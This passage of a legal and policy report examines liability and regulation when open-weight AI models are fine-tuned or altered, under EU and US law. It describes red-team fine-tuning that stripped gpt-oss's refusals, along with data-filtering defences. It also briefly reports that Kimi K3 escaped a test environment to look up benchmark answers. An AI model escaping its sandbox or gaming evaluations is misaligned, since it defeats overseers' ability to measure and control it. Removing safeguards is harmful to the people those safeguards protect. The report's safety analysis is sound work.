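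The original provider remains responsible for changes it foresaw. If it planned for annual retraining and assessed the effects in advance, a customer that retrains the system within the assessed limits has not substantially modified it. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and so how much work to leave to their customers. An open-weight model has no such assessment to serve as a baseline, which is another reason for its developer to publish a detailed account of how the model behaves.

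Modifying one AI system can also cause problems in another, unmodified system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider improves its accuracy for elderly patients, a change that the system's assessment had allowed. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should have checked the combination.

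The rule on changed purposes can apply without any technical change. A company that uses an ordinary chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. For more casual uses, opinions differ. Hacker and Holweg think that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates. Schnurr thinks the department's status is less clear when staff rank the candidates themselves and use the chatbot to summarise or compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

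### Guidance issued in 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments in June 2026. Under the revised timetable, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed sensitive purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

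The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on duties will come later.

One part of the draft could nevertheless move responsibility back to the original provider. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose may include high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. Koei's marketing undercut its warning to players in much the same way.

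The Commission also planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on substantial modification and responsibilities along the AI value chain, the series of companies that build, modify and use a system. In June, Schnurr described both as forthcoming, and neither appears to have come out since. Companies therefore have a numerical rule for modified models but only a general definition for modified high-risk systems.

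### The case for a bright line

The one-third rule is crude, but a company can apply it before it starts training. The company needs only the size of the model, the amount of data and a rough figure for the compute used in the original training. A rule based on the model's behaviour would leave the company unsure of its legal status until it had trained and tested the model, and the experiments on fine-tuning show that different tests can give different results.

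That uncertainty would be hardest on small firms. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and customising OpenAI models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of that year. Most modifiers would be doing something as harmless as training a model on repair records. If they all had to do a full evaluation, many would give up or ignore the rule, and regulators could not check them all.

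A Commission spokesperson made a similar argument for the 10^23 threshold, telling The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether the rules cover them (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

The one-third rule achieves certainty mostly by excluding nearly all modifiers from provider status, which weakens this argument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects only a few modifiers to become providers. A bright-line rule is most useful when it separates harmless cases from dangerous ones reasonably well, but this one treats the repair company and the maker of a hate bot the same.

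### Compute plus a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a second test, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier that crosses the threshold would normally become a provider. A modifier below it would have to think through what could go wrong, and would also become a provider if the scan revealed major risks.

The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to find ways a product or process might fail. They rank each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it might occur and how easily someone would detect it. A modifier could do a simple version without a full set of laboratory tests.

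Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Changing the weights to remove refusals would typically make the modifier a provider, however little computing power it took. The fine-tuning that led a model to accuse a law professor of a crime would typically do the same, because the modifier could have foreseen that training on news reports about named people might produce false accusations.

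The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, where the compute threshold cannot apply. A system prompt would normally pass, but one with instructions to produce hate speech might not. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would rarely matter, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files could.

Scanning for risks suits changes in a model's character better than computing power alone, but it is seriously limited because it finds only risks that someone can anticipate from the data and the intended use. A modifier who reviewed a set of harmless instructions or subtly wrong car advice might reasonably expect no major risk, though both kinds of data have made models less safe. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason for scanning, but it is also a reason why scanning may fail without some testing of the finished model.

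Modifiers would also have an incentive to scan carelessly, because a company that found a major risk would take on a provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to try to avoid becoming providers, and think companies should do so. A short standard test, run on both the original and the modified model, would be harder to manipulate than a written assessment and cost far less than a full evaluation.

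### California's SB 1047

California nearly adopted a different answer in 2024. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

The bill treated a copy of such a model, whether unmodified or fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, as a "covered model derivative". If the fine-tuning used at least that many operations and cost more than $10 million, the result became a covered model in its own right and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that threshold was about 30 per cent of the original computing power, close to the EU's one third. But the California figure was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share as original models grew.

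The main difference was below the threshold, where the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The original developer would thus have remained partly responsible for a small fine-tune that removed its model's refusals, whereas the EU's rules for models may leave no one responsible for it.

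That closed the gap for catastrophes but not for ordinary injuries, and it did not cover most models. The 32-billion-parameter model in the worked example used about a twenty-ninth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover it. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

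### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches that a government could combine: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and the general law of negligence.

Regulating modifiers directly lets an authority act against whoever made a dangerous change. It also covers a huge number of small companies and individuals, some of whom know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affect it.

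Rules for original developers apply to fewer and richer companies than rules for modifiers. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can vet customers, monitor their training data and end their access. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The authority might also be unable to act against a modifier who bypassed the developer's safeguards, and a cautious developer might forbid useful changes.

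Guidance is cheap and quick to issue, but careless or malicious modifiers can ignore it. Negligence law can deal with risks that no legislator predicted, but only after someone has been harmed, and that person may struggle to prove what either company did wrong.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If serious harm continued, a government could add duties for some modifiers. Under the test they sketch, a modifier of a regulated model would have duties if it had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risks. It would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that the modifier had dealt with it.

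This test depends on what the modifier knew, so it is fairer to people who cause harm by accident but less useful for finding such harm early. The table compares it with the two tests for modified models and omits the separate rules on high-risk systems.

| Modification | Commission's one-third rule | Hacker and Holweg's test | Williams and colleagues' test, if the original model is regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
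| New system prompt | Not a provider | Not a provider, unless the prompt creates a major risk | No duties, unless the prompt knowingly defeats safeguards or creates unacceptable risks |
| Industrial fine-tuning | Not a provider | Usually not a provider | Usually no duties |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Not a provider | Provider, if the scan reveals the risk | Duties if the modifier had reason to expect unacceptable risks |
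| Refusal removal | Not a provider | Usually a provider | Duties, if the change was deliberate and significant |
| Renamed model | Provider, if the training exceeds the threshold | Provider, if the training exceeds the threshold or the scan reveals major risks | Depends on the risk, with heavy computing as one warning sign |

Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate whether modified models are behind reported harms before regulating modifiers more widely. They found surprisingly few verified examples, and suggest this may be because a causal link is hard to prove. But such evidence is hard to find when the base model is hidden, so a government that waits for it should meanwhile require modifiers to record which model they started from and what they changed. This would cost a small firm very little.

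## Product liability: who answers for harm from a modified model

An injured person who knows which model caused the harm and who modified it still needs a law that makes the original developer or the modifier pay. Product liability law makes the manufacturer of a defective product compensate the people it injures, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. A claimant can also sue for negligence, but then has to prove carelessness. The original developer will want to show, in either case, that the model was safe when released.

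### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software as a product. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

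The recitals of the European Union directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) give AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg take the directive to cover models as well as systems, and a court would probably agree, because weights can do damage when a computer runs them. A developer that publishes only weights could still argue that a file of numbers is mere information. The recitals exclude mere information, such as the text of an e-book or a program's source code.

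The directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and loss of data not used for work. If a fine-tuned repair assistant gives a wrong instruction about a pressure valve, a scalded worker can claim for the injury, but the factory cannot claim for damage to its boiler. A law professor falsely accused of a crime in a model's output cannot claim for reputational damage, and a job applicant cannot claim for discrimination.

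National law covers those other harms, but often only if the claimant proves fault. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete feature was producing defamatory suggestions. Unlike Google, which could change its own service, a developer that has published a model's weights can correct only future versions.

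The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing the rules back.

Injured people will sue under the national laws that implement the revised Product Liability Directive, and some countries have yet to pass one. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished implementing the directive by late summer, and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. The Austrian justice ministry's draft had not become a government bill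 by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

National laws will also differ in places. The directive lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Countries may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer sued over an effect like emergent misalignment, which was unknown before 2025, might therefore win in Germany but lose in Finland.

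The new directive's start date could also put a developer and a modifier under different laws. A model that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old law, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If someone substantially modifies an older model and markets the result in 2027, the new directive will apply to the modifier, while the original developer can apparently still argue that software was not a product under the old law.

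### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as a manufacturer of that product. Where product safety law sets a threshold for a "substantial" modification, Article 4(18) adopts it. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

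Hacker and Holweg propose that courts take the threshold from the AI Act. If courts used the Commission's one-third rule for computing power, hardly any modifiers would qualify as manufacturers. Under Hacker and Holweg's own test, which also considers risk, someone who fine-tuned a model on hate speech would qualify. A court that applied the two conditions in Article 4(18) directly would probably agree with Hacker and Holweg, because neither condition mentions computing power.

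The condition about risk assessments could leave a careful developer worse off than a careless one. If the careful developer lists refusal removal among the changes it expects, that change may not be substantial, so the modifier may not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2). A careless developer that listed nothing would have the modifier as a second defendant to share the cost. The claimant might still be able to hold the modifier liable in the first case if it had put its own name on the model, because the directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one.

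Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier that becomes a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. For example, if a company changed only a model's tone and the modified model writes insecure code, the company could show that the original model writes the same insecure code and direct the claimant to the original developer.

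The word "part" suits machines better than neural networks. A mechanic can replace a car's brakes without touching the steering, but fine-tuning may slightly change every weight in a model. The exemption will be useful for AI models only if courts accept that a type of behaviour, such as writing code, can count as a part.

The original developer has a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the model reached the market. If the model was already defective, the developer cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing out that the modifier also contributed to the harm. It cannot rely on a disclaimer in its licence either, because the directive does not allow a contract to limit liability to the injured person.

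### Open licences and control

The developer also loses its defence if a substantial modification within its control caused the defect. Under Article 4(5) of the directive, a manufacturer controls any modification that it "authorises or consents to", and an open-weight licence expressly authorises modification. A literal reading could make the developer liable for defects in every derivative model. On that reading, modifiers would not become manufacturers under Article 8(2), because it covers only changes outside the original manufacturer's control.

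A court could avoid this result by distinguishing a general licence to modify a model from a developer's approval of a particular derivative that it has certified or promoted. Under the recitals to the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of someone else's component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. This suggests that consent means approving something fairly specific, although the recital is about components, and an open licence goes further than failing to forbid changes.

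In the integrity cases, an author who had consented to changes had a weaker complaint against the person who made them. Under the directive, a developer that consents to changes could also be liable for harm they cause.

The names of derivative models could also affect liability. The recitals extend it to anyone who authorises a third party to put their name or trademark on a product, because the name suggests that they helped to make it or accept responsibility for it. This could cover Meta, whose licence requires the name of a Llama derivative to begin with "Llama". Meta could argue that the name identifies the model the derivative was built from, much as "based upon" identified the source of the film in King's case. Google faces less risk because it doesn't allow "gemma" in the names of derivatives.

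The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face as a hobby would normally be exempt if the licence counts as free and open-source. If a company then builds the student's model into a product, the company, not the student, is liable for the model's defects.

The directive covers products that businesses give away, so a free release can still be commercial. Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not be exempt. A developer that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services would have a weak claim to the exemption. Its licence might also be too restrictive, because the recitals describe software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. Large hosting businesses, for example, need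 a separate agreement with Moonshot AI to offer Kimi K3.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer. If the claimant cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Companies that resell models therefore have a good reason to record who supplied each one.

### Machines with the guard removed

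American product liability law varies by state. Two leading New York cases concern machines whose owners had disabled a safety guard, which is much like training a model to stop refusing requests.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process. The machine injured a worker whose hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, because the plastics company had substantially altered it after the sale. A manufacturer has to sell a reasonably safe machine, but does not have to make safety features that nobody can defeat. The court applied this rule even to changes the manufacturer could have foreseen.

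In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about foreseeable modifications, even if *Robinson* bars a claim about the design. A 17-year-old had lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder after his employer, a grocery store, removed the guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard but no warning against using it without one.

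Some courts give foreseeability more weight in design claims. Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court accepted that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A claimant could use it to argue that a model's refusals were badly designed if a modifier could cheaply train them away. In New York, the developer would probably defeat the same argument by citing *Robinson*.

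The duty to warn would protect fewer people from AI models than from meat grinders. A label on the grinder might have reached the worker who used it, and a warning might help a company that downloads a derivative model without knowing that it no longer refuses harmful requests. But a criminal who wants such a model would ignore the warning, and the victim would never see it.

US courts have only recently begun to hear injury claims about large general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites early suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies. These suits concern chatbots that the companies ran themselves, so they leave open who should pay if someone outside the company has altered the model's weights.

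Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law suits such models better than product liability, and proposes making negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime, the claimant could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. This would help someone injured by a modified model that behaved this way, but the behaviour alone would not show whether the developer or the modifier had been careless.

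### Running both models on the same cases

Hacker and Holweg would also use their side-by-side test of the original and the derivative to divide liability. If the original gives the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, its developer is liable. If it does not, the modification must have caused the answer, and only the modifier is liable. If both the developer and the modifier contributed, they may be jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can recover the full amount from either.

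Suppose testers give each model the same 1,000 prompts. The share of the derivative's harmful answers that goes beyond the original's rate is:

added share = (rate after − rate before) / rate after

| | Original model | Derivative model | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 harmful answers (0.2%) | 180 harmful answers (18%) | 99% |
| Second example | 120 harmful answers (12%) | 180 harmful answers (18%) | 33% |

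In the first example, the modification almost certainly caused any particular harmful answer. In the second, both companies contributed, and about two-thirds of the harm might have happened without the modification. If the injured person lost €90,000, joint liability means that either company could have to pay all of it. The developer might then bear €60,000 of the cost and the modifier €30,000, although national law would decide the actual split. If the modifier was bankrupt, the developer would bear the whole loss, and the injured person would still be compensated.

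The comparison needs enough prompts. With 100 per model, the original in the second example would give about 12 harmful answers and the derivative about 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per model, the same difference in rates would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The totals can also be misleading. In the second example, the derivative might give harmful answers to the same 120 prompts as the original and to 60 more. Or the fine-tuning might have corrected 100 of the original's failures and introduced 160 new ones. The totals would be 120 and 180 either way, but the modification would then account for 160 of the derivative's 180 harmful answers, or 89 per cent. Testers should therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt, and run the prompt that led to the injury many times on both models.

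A low rate of harmful answers also does not prove that the original model was safe. If people asked it a million such questions, a rate of 0.2 per cent would mean 2,000 harmful answers. That might be tolerable in a model that writes birthday poems, but not in one that advises nurses on doses. Comparing the two models shows how much risk the modifier added, but a court still has to decide how much risk was acceptable in the original.

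Hacker and Holweg apply the method to a chatbot that discriminates between applicants for car insurance. If only the derivative discriminates, they would hold the modifier responsible, not the original developer. If the original discriminates in much the same way, all the companies involved are liable to the applicant, but the modifier and the company using the chatbot can reclaim everything from the original developer. Full reimbursement is fair if the modifier left the problem as it was, but too generous to the modifier in the second example, who made the problem worse.

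If the modifier keeps the derivative private, the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the modifier to disclose relevant evidence. If the modifier does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

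### When the modifier removed the refusals but the knowledge was inherited

Suppose a modifier trains away a model's refusals, and someone follows the modified model's instructions to make a poison that injures a third person. Under Hacker and Holweg's comparison, the modifier alone would be to blame, because the original model almost always refused requests for such instructions. But the modified model could give useful instructions only because the original developer had trained the original model on chemistry.

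A simple calculation separates the two contributions:

harmful answers = willingness × competence

Suppose the original model complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests and gives usable instructions in 80 per cent of those cases, so that it gives harmful answers to 0.8 per cent of the requests. If the modified model complies with 95 per cent and is equally competent, the rate rises to 76 per cent. If the original had contained little information about poisons and had given usable instructions in only 5 per cent of the cases where it complied, removing its refusals would have produced a rate of just 4.75 per cent. The injury therefore depends on both the modifier's change to the model's character and the capability the developer supplied.

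The reasoning in *Robinson* favours the developer. The manufacturer's machine produced the force that injured the worker's hand, but the court put the responsibility on the company that had cut the hole. By the same reasoning, a developer would not be liable merely because it had created a dangerous capability.

The developer would have a reasonable argument under EU law too. The recitals to the EU's product liability law say that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Deliberately removing safeguards to make a poison hardly fits that description. The claimant's best reply would be that the model was already defective when released, because its refusals were too weak to survive a little fine-tuning.

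If developers were liable for every capability that a derivative inherited, they would be liable for almost anything it did. A fraudulent letter written by a derivative depends on the original model's grammar, but good grammar is not a defect. Inherited capability is a better ground for liability when the knowledge is unusually dangerous and hard to find elsewhere, and the developer had reason to know that its safeguards would not last. The developer was then arguably careless to release the weights at all. The modifier should also be liable, because it chose to remove the refusals.

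### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states. The bill treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Its definition of a frontier model covers models that can perform at least two broad kinds of mental task and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control.

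A developer would not be treated as the manufacturer if someone else had made a "substantial alteration". The alteration would have to materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when the model was released or last updated. It would also have to be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to count legally. The developer would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the alteration happened and that it caused the harm.

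The definition covers changes in behaviour, so it deals with changes in character better than a threshold based on computing power. But it excludes routine fine-tuning, prompts, retrieval and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Anyone who publishes weights knows that people can then train the model on whatever they like, so an open-weight developer could almost never use the exception.

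The developer would apparently remain the manufacturer even if the effects of the fine-tuning were a surprise, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer should have expected the modification, not its consequences. Before 2025, a developer could not have predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it recommend violence, but it knew that people would train the model on code.

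The developer would not automatically be liable, since the claimant would still have to show that the model was defective. One factor for the court is whether the model's refusals were "reasonably robust" against removal by fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model for resale is a distributor under the bill, and could also be jointly liable for harm it helped to cause. The developer could not use a contract to make that company cover the developer's own liability.

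The bill is stricter on older models than the EU directive, because it would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. The developer of a hosted model could improve or withdraw it in response. An open-weight developer could do neither for copies already in circulation, so the bill could make it liable for a release it could not reverse.

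A rule based on what a developer knew may also discourage it from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can deter AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that tested how easily its model's refusals could be removed would create evidence that it had foreseen their removal. The words "should have known" reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, but a claimant would usually find it easier to prove what the developer knew from its own test results than to prove what it should have known.

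### Responsibility that follows control

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es by the founder of Drupal, the open-source website software, argues that each party should be responsible for the decisions it controls, and that releasing a model is only one of those decisions. The model's developer controls training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls what it displays about a model's origin and which files it checks. The company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can use and when a person must approve its actions, and users control deliberate misuse.

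A model may generate a command to delete a database, but the command can do damage only if a product builder has given the model enough access. Similarly, the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website just because the site runs on Drupal. It does take responsibility for fixing security flaws in its own code and telling site owners to upgrade.

This principle works well for system prompts and industrial fine-tuning, where the modifier usually knows much more about the intended use than the developer does. It protects a developer less when the model contains unusually dangerous knowledge. The same essay accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible and could be the last time anyone has meaningful control over a catastrophic risk. In that case, the developer controlled the most important decision, so the principle would support making the developer share the liability.

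In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, when it "reconfigures" the model by changing its limits on behaviour, its risks and the uses it suits. Zhang would base liability on the fine-tuner's control and impose a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process. Fine-tuners would also be responsible for their data and have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective standard would determine which expanded capabilities they should have foreseen.

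Under an objective standard, a modifier who now trained a model on thousands of insecure programs could not avoid liability by saying it had never heard of emergent misalignment. The records would also make Hacker and Holweg's comparison easier. But holding fine-tuners liable helps an injured person only if the fine-tuner can be identified and has money or insurance, and someone who releases a model anonymously may meet neither condition.

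Politicians in Washington have focused on AI developers and users. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Applying that rule to open weights would require deciding whether a derivative is still the original developer's model, and whether an action is "unintended" if the modifier wanted it and the developer did not.

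### Where foreseeability and the integrity test disagree

Removing a model's refusals brings the integrity test, which depends on what happened to the work, into conflict with foreseeability, which depends on what the developer could have expected. The removal can seriously distort the model, which helps the developer, but it is also easy to foresee, which hurts the developer. As a distortion becomes more common, it becomes easier to foresee and so helps the developer less in court, even though each altered model is just as distorted as before.

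A developer should not always be liable for a modified model that keeps its original character. Hacker and Holweg's model that falsely accuses a law professor is still recognisably the developer's work, but the accusation came from news reports the modifier had chosen, so the modifier should answer for it. Conversely, the developer of the renamed model should still answer for insecure code that the original model was already writing, even if the model's character has changed completely and its buyers have never heard of the developer.

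| Modification | Has the model lost its character? | Should the developer have expected this kind of change? | Who probably caused the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Only while the prompt is in place | Yes | Whoever wrote the prompt, if the harm stops without it |
| Industrial fine-tuning | Rarely | Yes | The modifier for new errors, the developer for old ones |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, in general terms | The modifier |
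| Refusal removal | Yes, if refusals were central | Yes | The modifier, using knowledge the developer supplied |
| Renamed model | Perhaps | Yes | Depends on whether the original had the same fault |

The third column contains the same answer five times because a developer that publishes weights can foresee almost any kind of modification in general terms. Foreseeability alone is therefore of little help in deciding when the developer should be liable.

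Courts could make foreseeability more useful by holding a developer responsible for a modification if there was evidence, at the time of release, that people were making that particular change to similar models and that it was dangerous. Removing the guard from Hobart's meat grinder would meet this standard, because Hobart knew that customers were doing it and began putting warnings on new machines the year after it made the one that injured Liriano. Removing a model's refusals would easily qualify too, but training on car-repair answers that happened to make a model violent would not have qualified before researchers published the effect.

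## What original developers do before releasing weights

An original developer that publishes weights can hardly claim not to know that modifiers remove refusals. But it can try to show that it took care before release, when it could still change what modifiers would receive. It might attack its own model, leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make the safeguards harder to remove. The evidence for these practices is uneven, and researchers have hardly measured the effect of some of the most common ones.

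### Testing the worst case

Developers usually report how often a new model refuses unsafe requests. Those refusal rates don't measure what someone could turn the model into by modifying it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied that risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools. They trained one version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

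They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

After modest adjustments to the training settings, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The biology training raised its scores substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss scored above o3.

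OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with the rival open models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But they used small data sets and did not try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A modifier in late 2026 can also use far stronger models to prepare training data than anyone could in August 2025. The tests measured capability, so they could not show whether a small data set would make gpt-oss hostile.

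In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Outsiders can also test a model if its developer offers it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A staged release like this lets the developer change its plans if testers or early users find a problem, but 11 days is a short time to find one. In August, when anyone could already download the weights, the model attracted scrutiny because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's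 answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Filtering the training data

A modifier who removes a model's refusals can use all of the model's knowledge. The developer can reduce that knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on filtered versions of it.

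The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped all these documents, which made up about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the looser version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

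The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions that O'Brien and colleagues used as a harmless substitute for knowledge of biological weapons. To teach the models the missing material, the researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Filtering therefore makes a model less competent at dangerous tasks, and a modifier cannot restore that competence just by training away refusals.

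The resistance has limits, because a determined modifier could easily train for longer than O'Brien and colleagues did. Their attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The models had originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. The researchers suggest that finding good training text may be the greater obstacle. They took theirs from a research project that had reportedly cost more than $200,000.

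The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions if someone put the necessary documents in the prompt. A second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The experiment covered only small models without chat training and relied on multiple-choice questions.

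OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction, and found similar biology scores. This may be because half of a large data set is enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed.

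Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. For the same loss of medical skill, this did less damage to other abilities than removing documents. It also worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine.

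*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, names the compute required as the main limitation of filtering and safety training. The filter itself can take little compute, so this limitation would mostly affect a developer that discovers a problem after training and has to start again.

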